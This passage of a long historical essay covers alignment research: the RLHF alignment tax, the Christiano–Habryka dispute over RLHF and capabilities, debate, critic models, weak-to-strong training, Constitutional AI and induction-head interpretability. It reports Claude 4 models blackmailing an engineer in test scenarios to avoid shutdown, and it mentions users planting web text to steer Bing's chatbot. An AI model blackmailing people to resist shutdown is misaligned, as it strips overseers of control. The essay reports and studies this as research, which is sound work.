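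| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the likeliest next event | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the repair. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model on some of the text GPT-3 had originally learned from. The quantity to maximize became the average of

R(x, y) + γ log π(z),

where *R* is the reward after the penalty for drifting, *z* is a passage of ordinary text, and γ sets how much it matters that the model can still predict such passages. A stronger drift penalty would have been simpler, but on the smallest model even a hundred times the usual β did not undo the losses.

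Without worked examples in the prompt, the repair raised HellaSwag above its starting point but hardly improved DROP. With a few examples, SQuAD, which had fallen from 69.8 to 52.0, recovered completely to 69.9, and DROP recovered most of the way. Some of the damage occurred before reinforcement learning. The DROP score without examples had already fallen to 15.8 after the first stage, when the model was only imitating contractors.

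Ouyang and colleagues cared about the alignment tax because a high one gives people a reason to use unaligned models. Researchers at Anthropic studied the tax at about the same time and got more encouraging results.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) began with an intervention that required no training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's input. Each showed a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They tested this on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python code, the conversations made the small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the conversations lowered scores slightly at every size. Reformatting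 the test changed scores much more than this, so little can be concluded from the drop.

Anthropic then applied RLHF itself to models of the same sizes. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, contractors tried to provoke bad behaviour. After RLHF, small models scored much worse on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same when it did. Training on conversation alone even improved the Python written by models already specialized in code. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses".

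Size cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost performance on some tests and Anthropic's much smaller one did not. The two groups mostly used different tests, and Anthropic's did not include translation or the two reading tests on which OpenAI's model lost most. Bai and colleagues pointed out that contractors had given nearly all their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The small models were learning from text unlike what they would have written, which may account for some of their losses.

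Anthropic's results still showed a tax from harmlessness training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. At one stage the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Contractors also found models trained only for helpfulness more helpful than models trained for both. So the bonus came mainly from helpfulness training, which customers would have paid for anyway.

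Bai and colleagues inferred from this that the timing of alignment research matters. Alignment training had reduced the performance of models below about 10 billion parameters, so a group that experimented only on small models would have wrongly concluded that alignment makes AI worse.

### More useful without knowing more

InstructGPT's training used less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into GPT-3, so it could teach the model few new facts or skills. OpenAI suggested that the training instead "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out by rewording prompts.

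A simple procedure shows how much can be gained this way. Suppose a model gives a good answer to some question one time in 20. A user who asks once will probably conclude that it can't do the task. Now let the model write 16 answers, and let a reward model that recognizes good ones pick the best. The chance that at least one of the 16 is good is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

The success rate has gone from 5% to 56%, although the language model is unchanged. Anthropic used this method, usually with 16 answers, to collect some of its data. RLHF builds the preference into the model, so that it needs to write only one answer. But both methods need an original model that sometimes gives a good answer.

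Bai and colleagues found some evidence that their training mostly worked like this. For much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and they thought the learning curves looked much like those from picking the best of several samples. They suggested that while this relationship holds, training might be concentrating the model on things it already does, and that a departure from it might signal something new. They also called the question subtle and "perhaps ill-defined", which seems right, since a model that answers correctly one time in a million has the ability in some sense, but not one anybody can use.

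"Capability" can mean what an expert can get out of a model with enough effort, or what an ordinary person gets on the first try. RLHF mostly improves the second, which is also what sells a product. Much of the argument over ChatGPT was about how much selling products speeds up the rest of AI.

### Christiano's defence

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and said they could not recall a consumer internet product growing faster. OpenAI said the underlying model came from its GPT-3.5 series and had finished its original training in early 2022.

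Some people who worried about advanced AI now blamed RLHF for starting a race. Christiano, who had since founded the Alignment Research Center, published a defence of his work in early 2023.

He argued that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions. A researcher who says that some problem would survive RLHF will convince few people if nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem. Building RLHF also tests the theory. In his view, much of the earlier alignment work solved problems that RLHF also solves, and was needed only if human feedback turned out to be far too expensive. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, build on RLHF. And researchers who avoided everything useful for making products might end up doing no engineering, and then be unable to implement their ideas when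 it mattered.

Experience with working systems gives this some support. Anthropic's contractors, for example, often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Bai and colleagues concluded that once a model's errors become subtle enough, human feedback stops penalizing them. By mid-2023 researchers had enough experience for Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues to write a long survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which separated the problems that better RLHF might solve from those that need another approach. The second group included people's inability to judge work on difficult tasks. Alignment researchers had predicted that problem years before, and by 2023 they could point to it in a product.

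Christiano also thought that others would have built RLHF anyway. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to revenue, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. As its commercial importance grew, it became more certain that someone would build it. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and found RLHF or something equally good.

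Christiano's remaining argument was that avoiding RLHF would lead to faster growth in AI investment later. If models stay awkward to use, people underestimate them and invest less. When people eventually notice what the models can do, spending rises faster, though from a lower base. Christiano expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, so he wanted progress to be slow at that stage. He thought the faster growth then would cancel most of the benefit of the earlier delay. He also thought it generally unwise to keep AI unhelpful on purpose, like lobbying against a simpler tax code so that voters will hate taxes more.

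The argument about a later jump depends on nobody using the extra time well. One reader objected that it would be better to have the delay and then agree not to rush. Christiano assumed that there would be no such agreement, and that a year of safety work in 2023 was worth much less than a year near the end. Both assumptions are plausible, but the history of RLHF can't confirm either.

### Habryka's reply

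Oliver Habryka, who leads the organization behind the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He credited ChatGPT with setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that its effect was equivalent to investing about $10 billion in AI capabilities. He said he had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed a bottleneck to selling language models, and that the people working on it had denied this.

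He also accused them of inconsistency. When they discussed the benefits of their work, they said it probably wouldn't happen without them, but when they discussed the harm, they said other people would have done it anyway. If others would soon have done the same work, both *a* (safety's gain) and *b* (capability's gain) are smaller. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to build RLHF, and that the value lay in having it sooner and in a cleaner form. That is consistent, but it implies that the harm also came sooner.

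Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable, mainly because he had a much smaller total in mind. Habryka put worldwide AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting internal spending at large companies. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By these guesses, $50–125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. He thought this was a modest share for the most successful AI product in years.

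$10 billion is only 2–5% of the total, which Christiano said he was probably happy to accept. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. As a check on the smaller figure, 2–5% more money for a year would produce 1 to 2.6 weeks of extra progress if progress were strictly proportional to money, and diminishing returns would reduce that. Christiano estimated one to four weeks for the whole decision to release ChatGPT.

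Habryka's own estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards general AI than most AI spending does, and so would count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that gives 3–10 weeks. He added the rest for further investment that the first wave would attract, and for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race completely. He also worried about the number of companies involved, because he expected regulation to be harder once Google and Microsoft were both committed.

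The result depends heavily on the total investment assumed. Another commenter doubted that large companies could spend so much so quickly, and guessed that the major ones would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. If that were the whole total, $10 billion would be 20% of it, or eight to ten weeks by Christiano's conversion. Changing this one uncertain number could have brought the two men close to agreement on the length of time.

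These figures describe ChatGPT, and getting from there to the effect of safety research takes two more steps:

speed-up from safety research = speed-up from ChatGPT × share due to RLHF × share of that which others would not soon have supplied.

Habryka put the share due to RLHF at half or more, which reduces his 8–16 weeks to at least 4–8. They disagreed most about the last factor, and neither gave a number for it. If it were a quarter, Habryka's estimate would fall to one or two weeks with the RLHF share at one half.

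Christiano separately estimated the effect of all his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including early language models as well as RLHF. He made a "wild" guess that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days in total. He thought this counted for something, but that bringing forward a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused by a week did no major harm and might even be good.

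### How much did RLHF matter?

The dispute was partly about two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to OpenAI's model index, the company trained the first with supervised learning on human-written answers and on the model outputs that people had rated highest. It trained the second, released a few days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that the second was a real but modest improvement. He thought ChatGPT owed more to its free public interface, to its training as a conversational assistant, and to how little the public knew about progress since GPT-3.

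OpenAI warned that different models might have learned from different data, so the gap between 002 and 003 could overstate or understate the effect of reinforcement learning. The comparison also leaves out much of what human feedback contributed, because people's ratings had already shaped 002. The gain from RLHF was modest compared with supervised training on highly rated answers, but that training also depends on collecting human ratings, which was a large part of the safety researchers' work.

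InstructGPT offers a more controlled test. In 73% of comparisons, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to one of the same size that only imitated human answers. That is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well". But the preferred model was also trained using rankings on 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues did not report how well imitation would have worked if the contractors had spent the same labour writing more answers.

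InstructGPT had been the default for ten months before ChatGPT without causing a comparable stir, but this may not support Christiano's view that the interface was important. OpenAI noted that the versions it sold used a slightly different training method from the published one. If commenters have read the model index correctly, customers did not get the reinforcement learning version until late November 2022, within days of the release of the chat format and the free web page. In that case, the effects of the method, the format and the web page can't be separated by date.

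Habryka thought he had better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine and users soon got it to produce threats and insults. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Bing showed that the next best method did not produce a viable product. Tests of average quality would have missed this failure. Another commenter expected RLHF to help only modestly with producing good answers and much more with avoiding bad ones, which large companies worry about when deciding whether to launch.

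If this is correct, the commercial bottleneck was a safety problem. Companies could not sell a chatbot that insulted its users, and fixing that helped both users and anyone raising money for the next model. But the case rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Bing's chatbot repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither of those used RLHF. Bing's chatbot also read web pages, and users were planting text online to steer it. Bing is weak evidence about RLHF until someone can separate these causes.

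Habryka's other evidence was that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He did not count Anthropic, because it employed many of the same people. In early 2022, DeepMind used human preferences to train GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations, but one of the researchers, Irving, had come from OpenAI, so that work was not independent either.

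Other groups were working on the same problem with other methods. Google trained a model called FLAN on a large collection of academic tasks rewritten as instructions, and a separate collaboration trained T0 in much the same way. Google also fine-tuned LaMDA on human ratings of its dialogue, using supervised learning. So capability researchers wanted models that follow instructions and hold conversations, and would have kept trying to build them even without RLHF. But their methods had not yet matched it. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

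This evidence suggests that a usable chatbot was coming anyway and that safety researchers brought it forward, though it is still unclear whether they did so by months or by a year or two. Christiano expected GPT-4 to close the gap between what models could do and what the public thought they could do, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. But GPT-4 also used RLHF, so its release date is weak evidence of when a company without RLHF would have had a similar success.

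The estimates in weeks also cover only *b*, and neither man estimated *a*, the time that safety gained. Christiano did give a reason to think *a* was smaller than he had hoped. He had expected methods that build on RLHF, such as debate, to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work, because researchers could have let someone else build RLHF and spent the time on methods that work better at small scale.

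## Using AI to help people judge AI, 2018–2026

Human feedback can train a model well only if people can tell good work from bad. A rater can check two summaries of a Reddit post by reading the post, but nobody can compare two programs of a million lines each by reading them through. When a rater misses a flaw, RLHF rewards the model for flawed work, and over many rounds the model may learn to produce work that merely looks right.

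In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three plans for using AI to help people judge AI systems. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote two of them. All three break a judgment that is too hard for one person into pieces that a person can manage.

### Three plans from 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate before a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns arguing, and each is rewarded if the judge picks it as the winner. For example, if someone asks where to go on holiday, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person may never have thought about the passport, but can judge each point once a debater raises it. The method works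 only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a question for experiments.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. For example, a judge who can test only one number at a time cannot practically check how many primes there are below one million. Suppose a debater claims there are 80,000, when there are actually 78,498. The opponent asks the debater for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The two counts have to add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks the debater to split it again. After about 20 halvings, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

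Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, calculations that stay practical as problems grow) can settle any problem in the class NP by checking one proposed answer. The same judge watching a perfect debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who follows a fixed procedure, so it is only an analogy for human judges.

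Dialogue systems were too weak in 2018 for a debate in words, so the researchers used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate between two named digits | Debate, judge free to pick any digit |
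|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Comparing the debate between two named digits with the judge alone is not quite fair, because the judge alone had to choose among ten digits. The researchers partly offset this by running a game for each of the nine wrong digits and counting the picture as a loss if any lie succeeded. In the last column, the judge could pick any digit and the liar could change its claim during the game, but accuracy still rose by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

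So the safety method also produced more accurate answers. It also borrowed heavily from capability research. The debaters chose pixels with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard technique in game-playing programs. Irving and colleagues described the Go program AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the judge. They considered it an advantage that progress in training programs to play against themselves would carry over to debate.

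*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the second plan, amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of the system being trained. To compare two designs for a public transport network, the person might ask one copy which design serves more people, another what each would cost, and a third what could go wrong, and then weigh the answers. The system learns to give the combined answer in one step. Its copies are then better assistants, so the person can answer harder questions with their help, and the cycle repeats.

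Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one, the system had to work out where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. For 40 repeats, the program asked where the item would be after 20, and then where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. The system needed 7,000 calls to the program to learn this task, whereas ordinary training on such problems took tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments could not show whether people can break up real problems in the same way, and they expected that imitating a person on realistic tasks might take "a high-quality language model".

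The third plan, recursive reward modeling, extends RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so the developers first train assistants to summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People can judge this work more easily than a novel, and they can then use the assistants' reports to rate whole novels. Leike and colleagues did not know whether mistakes would grow from one level of assistants to the next. They also wanted the alignment tax to be zero or less.

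Any developer would benefit from a way to train systems on work that people can't judge unaided. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their first reason for wanting such a method, ahead of safety. If the plans succeeded, they would probably speed up capabilities too. In 2018 the plans were too far from practical use to do much for alignment or capabilities.

### Debates in words

Some of this research did not require better models, because people could play the part of the AI. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano ran human debates at OpenAI, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

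Later experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, so a gap in knowledge stood in for a gap in ability. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not make judges more accurate, but the 2023 study found that it did, on the same set of questions. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 researchers attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger gap in knowledge, since Parrish's judges could read the story briefly.

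In early 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the AI debaters became stronger. This matters more than the average gain from debate, because a method for supervising very capable systems has to keep working as they improve. However, the debates were about stories, where a quotation that the judge can read often settles a dispute. Few disputes about a large program or a scientific theory are that easy to settle.

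### Models that criticize answers

A simpler kind of help is a written list of faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to answer questions about a passage and to criticize the answers (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One passage in their data is about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game.

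People who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Some of the extra flaws might have been imaginary, so a second test used summaries that people had written with one deliberately hidden flaw. Other people found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of criticisms that the summaries' writers considered valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without.

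Saunders and colleagues also found that large models could use critiques to improve their own summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. This was a possible but weak capability side effect, since having the model rewrite its answer several times without critiques and keeping the best version seemed to work at least as well. Even large models seemed to recognize flaws they did not state, and this gap did not clearly shrink with model size.

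Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of it. Because they had planted the bugs, they could easily see which critiques caught them. CriticGPT caught many more hidden bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task.

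CriticGPT also helped outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second person rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT's critiques included invented bugs more often than people's did, but contractors who worked with it wrote critiques that were about as thorough as its own and included fewer invented bugs.

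McAleese and colleagues described scalable oversight as work that improves the human judge and not the underlying model. But their model, CriticGPT, finds bugs in code, which is a skill that programmers pay for. The researchers estimated that OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in the original training to match CriticGPT on hidden bugs just by using a larger model. They also noted that models that are good at finding bugs could help attackers, though they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to matter.

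The benefit for alignment is less certain. The researchers assumed that better ratings would produce better models but did not test this, because training separate models with and without AI-assisted ratings cost too much. OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (June 2024) that it was only beginning to add such critics to its rating process.

### Constitutional AI

By then Anthropic had gone further and trained an assistant to be harmless without any human ratings of harm (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). People supplied 16 written principles and some worked examples, and a model applied them in two stages.

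The first stage started with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, it complied. The researchers then prompted it to identify what was harmful about its answer, using a randomly chosen principle, and to rewrite the answer. The new answer explained that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers.

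In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to a harmful request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices and from about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

The resulting assistant was less harmful than equally helpful assistants that Anthropic had trained on human ratings of harm. It was also almost never evasive, unlike Anthropic's earlier assistant. The method therefore lowered the alignment tax of harmlessness training. However, part of the improvement came because Anthropic now told raters to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older assistants had learned from ratings that rewarded evasion. Too much training also produced bad habits, such as replying to most hostile prompts with "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

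Anthropic was using the method for Claude, its commercial assistant, by 2023. AI ratings are also cheap, and other developers soon used them to make models more useful in general.

### Weak supervisors for strong models

Critics and debates improve supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), including Leike and Sutskever, studied what happens if supervision stays poor. They worked on an OpenAI project about controlling AI systems much smarter than people. No such systems were available to study, so they used a small model to supervise a large one.

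They first trained the small model on correct answers to some task. It then labelled new examples, with mistakes, and the large model learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes exactly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

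With a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

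"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) rested on the hope that a strong model already knows whether, say, its code does what the user asked, so that weak supervision only has to bring this knowledge out. But its tests measured accuracy on standard benchmarks and chess puzzles, so any success was by definition a capability gain. The paper also pointed out that the method would make existing models easier to align. The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem, because GPT-4 had read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work.

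Later research has mostly focused on improving the supervisor. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several weak models and produced better students than before. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, traced the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective, and warned that training for too long makes the student copy its supervisor's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026) examined how to choose a weak supervisor.

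### From principles to reasons

The 2022 principles were short, and Bai and colleagues chose them in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research. On 22 January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a document that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, described how Anthropic uses such a document in training. The work began after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The models were already acting on their own with software tools, but nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour still consisted of chat.

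The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, similar to the tests, in which an assistant resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values. The most efficient data were conversations, quite unlike the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests.

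Claude produced the advice by writing an answer and then rewriting it to fit the constitution, much like the first stage of Constitutional AI. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The effect of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

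Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution, but not skill at programming or mathematics, so their results are no evidence of a capability gain or an alignment tax. A large gain seems unlikely, since a model learns little about its other work from advice on ethical dilemmas. The method is therefore one of the better candidates for alignment research with a small *b*, the time by which the research brings capabilities forward. Its main overlap with capability research is in inputs, because Claude models wrote the training data. The researchers warned that the method would not stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards, and that their tests could miss dangerous behaviour.

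### When each method could be tried

| Method | Proposed | First shown to work | First used in a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | May 2018 | 2018 on digits; 2023 on stories | None known |
| Amplification | October 2018 | 2018, on toy problems | None known |
| Recursive reward modeling | November 2018 | First step only, as critics, in 2022 | None known |
| Model-written critiques | 2018, within the plans above | June 2022 | Work under way at OpenAI in June 2024 |
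| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | December 2022 | 2023, Claude |
| Weak-to-strong training | December 2023 | December 2023, on benchmarks | None known |
| Training on reasons and constitution documents | Published May 2026 | Published May 2026 | November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 |

McAleese and colleagues wrote that debate and recursive reward modeling came "before they were practically viable". On this view, the methods only became usable years later, when models could write useful critiques. Much of the evidence supports this. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues believed that models had "only recently reached a scale" at which they could criticize realistic work. They were also surprised by how helpful the critiques from InstructGPT-style models were, since nobody had trained those models to write critiques. That suggests the ability came mostly from general progress in language models and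 not from research on critiques.

Constitutional AI had to wait for models with better general language ability, of which writing critiques is one part. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a better answer, small models did worse but large models did about as well. The critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The method needed a model that could recognize harm and rewrite an answer on request, even if it couldn't explain what was wrong. Larger models were also better at recognizing harm, and Bai and colleagues expected models somewhat larger than theirs to match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

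Some of this work could have been done sooner. The physics debates of 2020 involved no AI, and researchers could have run many more experiments like them. OpenAI also had GPT-3 two years before it published its work on critics, so some of the delay may have come from a shortage of people or from other priorities, such as getting basic RLHF to work first.

Later researchers built on the early plans, and some of them had helped write those plans. Leike co-wrote the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling, both OpenAI papers on critics, the weak-to-strong paper and, after moving to Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why*. Despite this early start, the methods were not ready before they were needed. By the time OpenAI began adding critics to its rating process, McAleese and colleagues thought that models had already passed the point where typical people could reliably judge their output without help.

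## Interpretability research and its uses, 2020–2026

Debates and critics help people judge a model's output, while interpretability researchers study the computation that produces it. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent something, such as a curve in a picture or text in French. They also look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a step of the computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer these circuits in detail.

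The safety motive for interpretability research is that a model might behave well only while people are watching. Amodei has argued that deception is hard to detect when nobody can see inside the model. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 summary, describes how Olah's team at OpenAI wanted to audit networks without having to "get lucky". The team measured its progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another tries to work out what is wrong.

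Interpretability research has always shared people with capability research. Anthropic's main paper on induction heads lists Amodei and Brown among its authors, along with Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from AI companies, universities and safety nonprofits, including Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the early human feedback papers.

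### Induction heads

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which let a token collect information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. In the text "The cat sat. The cat", the first head adds to each token information about the token just before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". At the second "cat", the other head, in a later layer, searches for a token that followed "cat" before, finds "sat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

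The second head, the induction head, follows the rule that if B came right after A earlier in the text, B is likely to follow the next A. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared side by side in training, so the model cannot simply have memorized common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This ability lets a user teach GPT-3 a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. They measured in-context learning as the model's error on the 500th token minus its error on the 50th, following an approach from the scaling-laws research. They trained 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improves. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner or later,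 the timing of the improvement shifted too.

In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed induction heads from larger models as they predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

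### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Nine months after Anthropic's paper, six researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo used its ideas to design a language model. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted a cheaper substitute for attention. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary *x* of fixed size. With *u* as the input and *y* as the output at step *i*,

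x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i and y_i = C x_i + D u_i,

where training sets the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The work grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but these models were worse at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, the input contains a special token, whatever follows it, a stretch of other tokens, and the special token again. The model has to produce what followed the special token the first time. In associative recall, the input contains pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and the model has to answer "2". Fu and colleagues cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that such tasks explain most in-context learning. They credited associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, which predates the transformer.

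State space models did badly at both tasks, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the text. Their new layer, H3, supplies both. It computes three signals from each token, called *Q*, *K* and *V*, and combines them as

output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V).

"Shift" is a state space model that delays its input by one step, and "memory" is another that keeps a running total. This is a simplified version of how one part of the layer, responsible for the key "a", answers "a 2 c 4 a":

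| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K, shifted by one step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V: the token's value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shift has the same function as the first attention head in Anthropic's circuit, which gives each token information about what came before it. Multiplying by *Q* does roughly what the induction head does. An appendix to the paper describes how two layers of attention can solve associative recall, and cites Anthropic's construction as the inspiration for that description. The layout with *Q*, *K* and *V* came from linear attention, an older attempt to make attention more efficient.

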